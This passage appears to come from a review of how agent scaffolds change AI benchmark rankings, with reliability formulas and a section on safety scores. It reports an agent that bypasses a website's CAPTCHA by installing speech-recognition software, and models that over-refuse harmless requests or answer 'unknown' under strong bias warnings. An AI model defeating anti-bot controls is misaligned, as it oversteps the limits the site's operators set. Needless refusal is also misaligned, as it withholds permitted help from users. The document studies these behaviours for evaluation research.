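| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trails it by 19 in PI. A five-task lead in a single run is weak evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands. The 24-task swing between the scaffolds is much harder to explain by chance, so the scaffold almost certainly changes how the two models compare. The ranking is more stable lower in the table, where Kimi and DeepSeek come fourth and fifth in every scaffold.

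The companies' own scaffolds were not always the best for their models. Claude solved 31 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, five fewer than in OpenHands, though Claude Code was its best scaffold on the other two benchmarks. GPT solved 35 tasks in OpenAI's Codex, which was not its best scaffold on any of the three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best scaffold also depends on the benchmark, since it changed between benchmarks for four of the five models. Several of these changes rest on tiny margins. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best scaffolds for GLM and DeepSeek each beat the next one by a single task. On another benchmark, GLM's best scaffold led by 0.15 points out of 100. The evidence that the best scaffold changes with the benchmark is weaker than the evidence that scaffolds suit some models better than others.

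Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, and the records of its runs suggest why. In OpenHands, Kimi often called the editing tool without supplying the required text, and OpenHands ended 48 of its runs because it kept repeating the same failing action. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing, and Kimi did not make the mistake there. In PI, errors in the connection to the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which protected it from the kind of hang that stopped Kimi in GIMP. openJiuwen may also have had an advantage because the researchers assembled it themselves from a software framework and, on two of the benchmarks, had it show the model how much time was left.

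In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a register, with partial credit for each completed part. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39 points, partly because the model kept calling a file-reading tool that the Goose scaffold does not have.

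Six of the seven scaffolds were the best choice for at least one model, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in six scaffolds and trailed by only 0.7 points in the seventh. Yao and colleagues also chose a separate scaffold for each model using some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. This changed average scores by at most 0.14 points compared with using one shared scaffold, so many of the apparent best matches reflected small differences or chance.

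The choice had a larger effect on the share of tasks completed in full, which separate scaffolds raised by 2.5 to 2.7 points. GLM-5.3 earned full credit on 36 per cent of the tasks in OpenCode and 22 per cent in Codex, although its average scores were less than 2 points apart. The apparent size of a scaffold effect can therefore depend on how the benchmark is marked.

Unlike the GAIA experiment, Harness-Bench suggests that stronger models are less affected by the scaffold. The correlation between a model's average score and its variation across scaffolds was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation is automatic, because one very bad result lowers a model's average and raises its variation.

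### Small differences in score, large differences in tokens

Vats and Golev (July 2026) reported much smaller effects in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, once each, with a 15-minute limit.

| | Qwen 3.6 Plus, per cent solved | MiniMax M2.5, per cent solved | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
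|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50 | 46 | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Each model's success rate differs by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and Qwen leads in all three. But 50 tasks are too few to show that the effects are small. For the 8-point difference, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. For the difference between Goose and OpenCode with Qwen, it runs from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. The results are compatible with no effect or with one as large as most of those in Harness-Bench.

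The forty-fold difference in tokens is doubtful because Goose's figures work out at only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. An agent normally sends the model its growing record at every turn, which should take far more. Vats and Golev had to use a single total for Goose, without a split into input and output, and it may not count the same tokens as the totals for the other scaffolds. On Harness-Bench, OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose (331,000 against 249,000). Scaffolds still differ greatly in cost. GPT-6 Astra solved more of Terminal-Bench 4 in PI, at $4.66 per task, than in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94.

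The broadest evidence that model rankings stay stable comes from a study by Ndzomga, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, that covered 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks. However, the GAIA experiment and Terminal-Bench 4 show clear model-by-condition interactions.

### Why the studies disagree

The models' range of ability explains much of the difference. Ndzomga compared more than 70 model configurations, and a group that large probably includes both weak and strong models, which stay in the same order even if models with similar scores swap ranks.

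If we rank Harness-Bench's ten models separately in each scaffold, the average correlation between two scaffolds' rankings is 0.64. GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly always first, and Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B are nearly always at the bottom. The other seven models have averages within 2 points of one another, and among them the correlation is only 0.04. Changing the scaffold therefore mostly reorders models with similar average scores.

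The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. Software engineering has the largest published gaps for a single model, in per cent of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9 | 55.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 | 62.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34 | 68 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium reasoning | 12 | 46 |

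Zhang and colleagues collected all of these results except the second, which *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* takes from work by Pimpale and colleagues. The last two rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which also found a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. These two rows compare a general-purpose scaffold with SWE-agent, which was built for repairing software, so a large gap is expected. The order of the two models stayed the same, with Claude 22 points ahead in both scaffolds.

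SWE-bench Pro results show the danger of comparing scores from different scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the top six models scored within 4.9 points of one another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, a gain about twice the gap between first and sixth place. These results come from a vendor's website and from scaffolds built by different teams, so they do not show which scaffold feature caused the gain.

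Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They built a minimal scaffold without retries or summaries, an improved one with both, and a full one that also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. From the minimal to the full scaffold, GLM-5.1 gained 13 points, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 gained 8.5 each. Because the minimal scaffold was deliberately poor, gains of this size are more likely here than in a comparison of mature products.

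They also report that a pair of models changed order between two scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. They picked three models whose scores on a public leaderboard were within a point of one another, which makes reversals easy. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one answer in 200, and those three were ties in the first of the two runs.

Even with the same models and scaffolds, a scaffold's effect can depend on the benchmark. In Li and colleagues' grid, the gap between Claude's best and worst results in the four shared scaffolds was 7 points on TUA-Bench (general terminal tasks), 10 on a benchmark of professional work, and 27 on Terminal-Bench 4. For Opus on GAIA, the gap was 3 points on Level 1 and 28 on Level 2. Harder tasks often need longer runs, which give a scaffold more chances to help or hurt.

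### Which tasks change

The broad order of task difficulty stays the same when the scaffold changes. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) sorted 420 office tasks into three levels, from a single direct request to a chain of steps with conditions and checks. Success rates ranged from 23 to 76 per cent across 124 combinations of model, scaffold and tool interface. The first level was the easiest in all 124, and the second was easier than the third in 122. However, each level's success rate is an average over at least 105 tasks, so many individual tasks could change places without changing this order.

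Results on individual tasks differ between scaffolds. Li and colleagues compared Kimi's result on each task in openJiuwen with its result in the next best scaffold for that benchmark. Across the three benchmarks, Kimi scored higher with openJiuwen on 55 tasks, lower on 27 and the same on 200. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the scaffolds were equally good (p is about 0.003). Kimi attempted each task only once, so the 27 losses may be noise, or openJiuwen may make those tasks harder.

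A pattern across related tasks is better evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) between scaffolds. Yao and colleagues marked 71 of their tasks as requiring the agent to recover from an interruption or failure. With Gemma, OpenCode beat Goose by 16 points on these tasks and by 3 on the others. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Goose led by about 4 points on the recovery tasks. If these differences are real, the scaffold changes which tasks are hard, and the effect depends on the model.

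Scaffolds with the same overall success rate can still differ in which tasks they solve. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands and OpenCode had the same overall rate, but OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts to write a program from scratch and OpenCode in only 6. Both models attempted the same eight tasks, which are too few to be sure that the scaffolds differ on this kind of work.

Starace registered a prediction of this kind, that planning first would help most on questions with an attached document. The prediction was right for one of ten combinations of model and level and clearly wrong for four, and the one success disappeared when the software errors were excluded. The test was weak because only 16 questions had an attached document. On Level 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all such questions correctly in ReAct, so no other scaffold could have done better.

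A scaffold can also make a task easier for a reason that has little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. On one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of these scaffolds ended the run there, and the model scored 0. The third, openJiuwen, automatically told the model to continue. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and scored 1. Whether the higher score in openJiuwen shows more skill depends on whether getting past a CAPTCHA is part of the ability being measured.

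None of these studies estimates each task's difficulty separately for each scaffold. The GAIA data would be a good place to start, because they include three attempts per question and two scaffolds with identical tools. An analyst could fit the five-term model to those two scaffolds and test whether the item shifts exceed the variation among attempts. With only five models, three of them from one family, the test would detect only large shifts.

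### When a rerun looks like a new scaffold

A small test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a scaffold effect. The researchers ran three models once in each of the four scaffolds of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. Every run used the same 15 retail tasks. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

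| | Tool-calling | Few-shot | Act | React |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 |

GPT-4o's best and worst scores across scaffolds differ by four tasks, or 27 percentage points. It ties with Sonnet in one scaffold and comes last in another. The researchers then repeated one combination, Sonnet with tool-calling, without changing anything, and Sonnet solved 13 tasks instead of 11. This 13-point difference would have looked like a scaffold effect if the second run had been labelled as a new scaffold.

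If a rerun typically changes the result on two of the 15 tasks, a single score has a standard deviation of about one task. The best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would then differ by about two tasks on average. The observed differences are three, three and four tasks, so noise could account for more than half of their combined size. Some of the effect is probably real, because React came last for all three models. If the scaffolds were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models only about one time in 16. The noise estimate is rough because it comes from one repeated cell, and the researchers present the whole comparison as an estimate, not a test.

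The same rate of change gives a rough estimate of the noise in Terminal-Bench 4, where each configuration also had one counted run. About eight of its 63 tasks would change between solved and unsolved in a rerun, and the difference between two configurations' scores would have a standard deviation of about three tasks. Chance could therefore explain Claude's five-task lead over GPT in OpenHands and every case in which the best scaffold won by a single task, but not GPT's 19-task lead in PI. Three runs of each configuration would reduce the standard deviation to less than two tasks.

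## How reliable is a ranking of models once scaffolds can vary?

A precise ranking of models in one scaffold can still be a poor guide to how they would compare in another. In the largest analysis so far, rankings of model-scaffold combinations were highly reliable on all nine agent benchmarks, but the reliability of model rankings ranged from fairly good to very low. Reliability differs because the two kinds of ranking have different objects of measurement, the psychometricians' term for what a score is meant to describe.

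The analysis uses generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. An analyst splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and the interactions between them, then decides which parts count as signal. A company that buys a coding agent will use the model and scaffold together, so a good match between the two counts as signal. A researcher comparing models would treat that match as error, because it might not carry over to another scaffold.

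A test for differential item functioning (DIF) checks whether particular items shifted between conditions. Generalizability theory estimates the typical size of such shifts across all items, without identifying which items shifted. Unlike a list of flagged items, it also shows how much each kind of variation affects a ranking.

### From variances to reliability

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, start from an equation for one model attempting one task in one scaffold. With T for task and S for scaffold, it is

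log-odds of success = μ + M + T + S + MT + TS + MS

Here μ is the overall average, M is the model's ability, T is how easy the task is, and S is how much the scaffold helps every model on every task. MT is a model's particular success with a task, TS is the extra help a scaffold gives all models on a task, and MS is how well a model suits a scaffold. This is the five-term model with scaffolds as the conditions and MT added. Every term except μ is a random draw with mean zero, and the analyst estimates each term's variance, written σ²(M), σ²(T) and so on.

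If two models attempt the same task in the same scaffold, subtracting one equation from the other gives

difference = (M₁ − M₂) + (MT₁ − MT₂) + (MS₁ − MS₂)

T, S and TS cancel because they are the same for both models. A scaffold therefore cannot change the order of the models if it helps them all equally, whether on every task or only on some. MS remains because a scaffold can suit one model better than the other.

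Now suppose each model attempts t tasks in each of s scaffolds. Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. The MT terms average out over the tasks, the MS terms over the scaffolds, and the random variation in single runs, σ²(E), over all t × s runs. Reliability is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from M:

reliability = σ²(M) ÷ [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MS)/s + σ²(E)/(t × s)]

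Suppose, for example, that M, MT and MS each have a variance of 1 and that σ²(E) is π²/3 ≈ 3.29, the variance due to chance in a single right-or-wrong result under a logistic model.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Error from MT | Error from MS | Error from single runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
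| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

With one scaffold, quadrupling the number of tasks barely raises reliability, which cannot exceed 0.50 however many tasks are added. Splitting the same 200 runs across four scaffolds raises it to 0.78. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for benchmarks graded by language models. If judges differ in which systems they favour, only adding judges, not items, reduces the resulting error.

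When the object of measurement is the whole system, S and MS become signal. TS becomes error, because systems with different scaffolds no longer share it:

system reliability = [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS)] ÷ [σ²(M) + σ²(S) + σ²(MS) + (σ²(MT) + σ²(TS) + σ²(E))/t]

If σ²(S) and σ²(TS) are also 1, 50 tasks give a system reliability of 0.97, so the same data would rank systems almost perfectly but models poorly.

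### Nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues' main dataset comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and has 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. They fitted the equation to each benchmark separately with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each variance. The table shows the median estimates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | System reliability | Model reliability | Model reliability, unlimited tasks |
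|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
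| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across benchmarks, system reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 and model reliability from 0.148 to 0.841. The three benchmarks with the most tasks, USACO (programming contests), Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) and GAIA, are among the four least reliable for ranking models. The largest gain in model reliability from adding unlimited tasks to a benchmark would be 0.097, on τ-bench Airline.

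Hardy and colleagues say this limit applies to the scaffold coverage in their data, but their estimates fit the formula only if s is 1, so the model reliabilities describe a ranking from a single scaffold. Averaging each model over two scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.54 to about 0.70 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and from 0.15 to about 0.26 on Online-Mind2Web. Those values are still far below the system reliabilities. But if every model had run in both scaffolds, the leaderboard's data could support more reliable model rankings than the table shows.

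### How often would two scaffolds disagree?

Hardy and colleagues also estimate inter-scaffold reliability, the correlation to expect between the models' scores in two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t] ÷ [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MS) + σ²(E)/t]

MT counts as signal here because a model that happens to do well on these tasks in one scaffold should also do well on them in the other. In the worked example with 50 tasks, the result is 0.49.

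The lowest estimate is 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web (95 per cent interval 0.004 to 0.577). The highest is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947), where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two scaffolds would put about 45 per cent of model pairs in opposite orders on Online-Mind2Web (30 to 50 per cent across the interval) and about 18 per cent on CORE-Bench Hard (10 to 28 per cent). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50 per cent of pairs.

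The benchmarks probably differ, because the two intervals do not overlap. The true gap is likely smaller than the estimated gap, since these are the two most extreme of nine results.

Inter-scaffold reliability can be low because models differ greatly in which scaffold suits them, or only because the models are close in ability. When σ²(M) is small, even a modest interaction between model and scaffold can reorder the models, as happened among the seven closely matched models in Harness-Bench. Differences in how closely matched the models were may also explain why smaller studies disagree. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same order of three models in three scaffold settings on 36 research and development tasks, while *When Agents Fail* (2026) found reversals within a benchmark. A reliability such as 0.15 therefore applies to a particular set of models on a benchmark, and the same benchmark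 could rank a more varied set reliably.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) concludes that the choice of model matters much more than the choice of scaffold, because average scores varied 5.2 times as much across its eight models as across its four scaffolds. This is useful evidence about the size of scores, but the paper's equation has no term for how well a model suits a scaffold. The only scaffold effect it estimates is S, which cancels when all models run in the same scaffolds. The result is therefore compatible with low inter-scaffold reliability.

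### Does the scaffold change which tasks are hard?

Hardy and colleagues also fitted one equation to all nine benchmarks together. They estimated an 84 per cent probability that σ²(TS) is larger than σ²(MT), so changing the scaffold probably alters the relative difficulty of tasks more than changing the model does. The two estimates are fairly close, with standard deviations of 1.03 for TS and 0.88 for MT on the log-odds scale.

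The size of TS is better established than the comparison, since its 95 per cent interval runs only from 0.93 to 1.14. The difficulty of tasks within a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2.41, so the expected correlation between task difficulties in two scaffolds is

2.41² ÷ (2.41² + 1.03²) = 0.85

Changing the scaffold therefore leaves the tasks in broadly the same order of difficulty, as it did for the office tasks in *OfficePrism*, but about 18 per cent of pairs of tasks would swap order. The same calculation for two models instead of two scaffolds gives a correlation of 0.88, with 16 per cent of pairs swapping order.

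These figures also imply a great deal of DIF. The difference between a task's TS terms in two scaffolds has a standard deviation of about 1.46, so roughly two thirds of tasks would shift by more than 0.64, which counts as large on the ETS scale. This would matter to an evaluator who chose a short set of tasks using difficulties estimated with another scaffold.

Two scaffolds picked at random from those in everyday use might shift the tasks less than these do. On most of these benchmarks, the leaderboard compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, which probably favours large shifts. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the data cannot show whether a scaffold has similar effects elsewhere.

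### What can two or three scaffolds show?

Two or three scaffolds give little basis for estimating how much scaffolds vary. *Fixed or random?* reports a rule of thumb in ecology that estimating the variance between groups takes at least five groups, or sometimes eight, though the minimum is much higher in other fields and the thresholds seem arbitrary. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, notes that variance is hard to estimate with fewer than five groups, but that estimates of average effects need not suffer.

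The problem is clearest for S, the average effect of a scaffold. Hardy and colleagues report near-zero absolute reliability on several benchmarks. Absolute reliability concerns the scores themselves, not their order, so it matters when a company's policy sets a threshold score. S counts as error in this measure. On GAIA, their Bayesian analysis of the raw scores attributes 47 per cent of the variance to S, while a standard fit of the same equation attributes 4 per cent. With only two scaffolds, the Bayesian method's assumptions largely determine the estimate, so the near-zero figures are weak evidence.

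Model reliability depends on MS, not S. An analyst can estimate MS from two scaffolds if many models ran in both, but on some benchmarks hardly any did. The number that ran in both can be calculated from Hardy and colleagues' counts of models and of model-scaffold pairs. The last column of the table below uses the variances from their maximum-likelihood fit, which makes no prior assumptions about the size of the variances.

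| Benchmark with two scaffolds | Models | Models run in both | Model reliability, Bayesian | Model reliability, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 21 | 13 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| USACO | 13 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 |

The methods disagree most on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where only two models ran in both scaffolds, and USACO, where only one did. With so little overlap, the data can hardly distinguish a good model from one that suits its scaffold, so the published reliabilities for these two benchmarks deserve little weight. The low reliabilities for GAIA and Online-Mind2Web are better supported.

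Another weakness is that most combinations of model, scaffold and task ran only once, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate chance from a three-way interaction. This hardly matters for a ranking of models, because both count as error. But a fault that affects a whole run, such as the service error that ended hundreds of Claude runs in the GAIA experiment, would look like a poor match between model and scaffold. Such faults would make model rankings seem less reliable than they are, and system rankings more reliable. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. It runs every model in every scaffold several times, so the analyst can separate the interaction from differences between repeated runs.

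The formula also assumes that the scaffolds are random draws from a larger population. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a source of variation is random if researchers want to generalise beyond the cases they observed, and fixed if they do not. Messing treats comparable prompt wordings as random but the scoring method as fixed, and recommends reporting how much the result changes with the scoring method. Scaffolds are harder to classify. Several general-purpose coding agents might count as draws from one population, but a scaffold with a web browser and one without may not test the same ability. If they don't, an average over the two has no clear meaning, and separate rankings would be more useful.

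Hardy and colleagues also count each reasoning setting as a separate model, so GPT-5 with high effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort are two of the 54. This suits a reader who is choosing a setting as well as a model. But for a reader comparing GPT-5 with competing models, part of σ²(M) is the effect of reasoning effort, which would be error if the setting could vary. Counting settings separately can raise reliability if effort changes scores a lot, or lower it if it adds near-copies. Near-copies also probably make the published intervals too narrow, as closely related models usually do.

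In a smaller analysis, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treated both scaffolds and benchmarks as random, with five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks. It estimated a reliability of 0.25, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to distinguish a useless ranking from a very good one.

### Pooling benchmarks

Adding benchmarks is another way to spend runs, if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Each benchmark favours some models over others, and a wider set averages out those advantages just as more scaffolds average out MS. With B for benchmark, b benchmarks and t tasks on each, the formula becomes

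reliability = σ²(M) ÷ [σ²(M) + σ²(BM)/b + σ²(MS)/s + σ²(BMS)/(b × s) + σ²(MT)/(b × t) + σ²(E)/(b × t × s)]

BM is a model's advantage on one benchmark, and BMS is a match between model and scaffold that exists only on that benchmark. If the total number of tasks, b × t, stays the same, spreading them over more benchmarks reduces the BM and BMS terms and leaves the other terms unchanged.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the full set costs more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144. The gain depends on the extra benchmarks separating models as well as the existing ones do. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, reliability fell most without CORE-Bench Hard, which separates the models best.

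In the pooled figure, unlike the single-benchmark reliabilities in the first table of results, M means ability that carries over to other benchmarks, so a model that excels only at airline customer service gets little credit for it. A reader who needs an airline agent would learn more from τ-bench Airline alone.

Using more scaffolds would still improve reliability, even with the same number of runs. The variances from the pooled analysis imply a reliability of about 0.75 for 42 tasks on each of nine benchmarks in one scaffold. Splitting the same 378 runs per model into 14 tasks per benchmark in each of three scaffolds raises it to about 0.86. These estimates are rough because the variances for MS and BMS are uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to set up each new scaffold.

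In one of two checks that support the pooled approach, Hardy and colleagues drew random sets of 15 tasks per benchmark. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average. Because the smaller sets kept the same scaffolds, this check shows that fewer tasks can produce a similar ranking, but not that the ranking would hold with new scaffolds.

For the other check, they compared the pooled ability estimates with results on four outside benchmarks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of the nine scores. The pooled estimates did better on all four, but with only six to 20 models in each comparison, none of the differences was statistically clear.

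### A study in which prompts mattered less

Generalizability theory can be applied to prompts in the same way. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) did this and found that prompts had little effect on which model did best. Hardy and Kim had 16 language models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. Each model used a basic prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with more detail about the rating scale. They then split up the variation in the models' errors, measured as the squared gap between a rating and an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned.

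| Source of variation | Share of variance, per cent | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 2 to 18 |
| Prompt | 2 | 0 to 58 |
| Model by prompt | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Model by prompt by transcript | 14 | 4 to 17 |

The small share for the prompt's average effect is very uncertain because three prompts are too few to estimate it, just as two scaffolds are too few to estimate S. The small model-by-prompt share, which is the one that matters for ranking models, is less uncertain because it is based on 48 combinations of model and prompt. With unlimited transcripts and rating tasks, a ranking from one prompt would have a reliability of about 7 ÷ (7 + 2), or 0.78, close to the upper end of the range for agent benchmarks with one scaffold.

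The comparison with scaffolds is loose, because Hardy and Kim analysed errors in predicting pupils' learning, not success on tasks. They also treated a prompt for step-by-step reasoning as just another wording, although it may change the construct being measured.

The terms that involve the prompt together account for about 24 per cent of the variance, and more than half of that is the interaction of model, prompt and transcript. Changing the prompt therefore mainly changed which lessons a given model misjudged, and had much less effect on which model made the smallest errors overall.

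## Do safety and fairness scores hold when the evaluation condition changes?

Safety and fairness scores often change with the evaluation condition, and the same change can make one model look safer and another less safe. A small change, such as adding a user's name to the prompt, may have no visible effect. A larger one can alter the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure, which makes these scores harder to interpret than ability scores.

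### Tendency and ability

Most safety and fairness scores describe what a model tends to do, whereas ability scores describe what it can do. If a mathematics score rises when the model gets more tokens, the higher score is usually better evidence of ability, because a model can easily fail at a task it is able to do but can seldom succeed at one beyond its ability. With a tendency, there is no similar reason to prefer the higher or the lower score. If a model sides with users' political opinions 60 per cent of the time under one prompt and 30 per cent under another, the evaluator has to ask which prompt is closer to the use that the score should describe.

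*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) reports three scores for each tendency it measures. In one test, a model assigns tasks to workers and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. The litmus score runs from 0 (equality) to 1 (revenue). The competency score measures how well the model does when told to pursue only one of the goals, and the reliability score falls as the litmus score varies more between runs. Claude 4.1 Opus could clearly do the task, with a competency of 0.97, but its reliability was only 0.65. Its litmus score averaged 0.19, yet every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. The average therefore doesn't show that a minority of runs strongly favoured revenue.

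The definition of invariance still applies if θ stands for the strength of a tendency, but θ is less likely to stay the same in every condition. A model's readiness to agree may really depend on who seems to be asking and what answers it can give.

### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras, compares six models from early 2026 on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A sycophancy test checks whether the model sides with a user who has stated an opinion. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that sound harmful.

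Each model answered each question directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct gave the model a few simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were answers to sycophancy questions that came from the wrong version of Gemini.

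The table shows the change from direct answers in percentage points, where a minus sign means a less safe score.

| | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to count a scaffold as equivalent to direct answers if their scores were within 2 points of each other. ReAct and the critic both met this margin overall. The critic met it only because a large loss on BBQ offset gains on other benchmarks, so a different mix of benchmarks would have given a different result. Even when a scaffold meets the margin on a single benchmark, individual models may not, because the result is an average over models. ReAct barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it raised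 DeepSeek V3.2's by 6.8 points.

A total score can also rise while part of the result gets worse. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37 per cent, down from 57), which raised its score. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests (83 per cent, down from 94).

The critic's effect on BBQ is a clear item-by-condition interaction. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, while others can be answered from the passage. The critic raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent but lowered it on the others from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. On the log-odds scale, the gap between the two kinds of question widened by about 1.8, nearly three times the shift that ETS calls large.

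The wording of the critic's instructions probably matters more than the extra step. In a second experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. Neutral instructions changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points, while the strongest warnings lowered them in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Under the strongest warnings, models answered "unknown" to 32 per cent of the questions that had a clear answer, up from 9 per cent with a direct call. Much of the fall in the "safety" score therefore reflects excessive caution rather than prejudice. Similar warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models.

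### Is it the scaffold or the question format?

Switching to map-reduce changes the question as well as the scaffold. Gringras traced the text through 150 map-reduce runs and found that half of the original prompts contained answer options, but almost none of the sub-questions did. The options reappeared only in the final step.

To study format separately, Gringras gave five models 220 questions both with options and as open-ended questions:

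| | With options, per cent | Open-ended, per cent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The scoring method also changed. A program read the chosen letters, while a language model judged the open answers. A judge that was lenient on every benchmark would have raised the MMLU score as well, but this judge had separate instructions for each benchmark, so it may have been lenient on only some of them.

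In the same experiment, Gringras tested a scaffold in which three copies of the model each saw the whole question. On multiple-choice questions, the scaffold and a direct call each gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100. On open-ended questions, the scaffold gave 837 and the direct call 843, so extra calls alone had little effect on either total.

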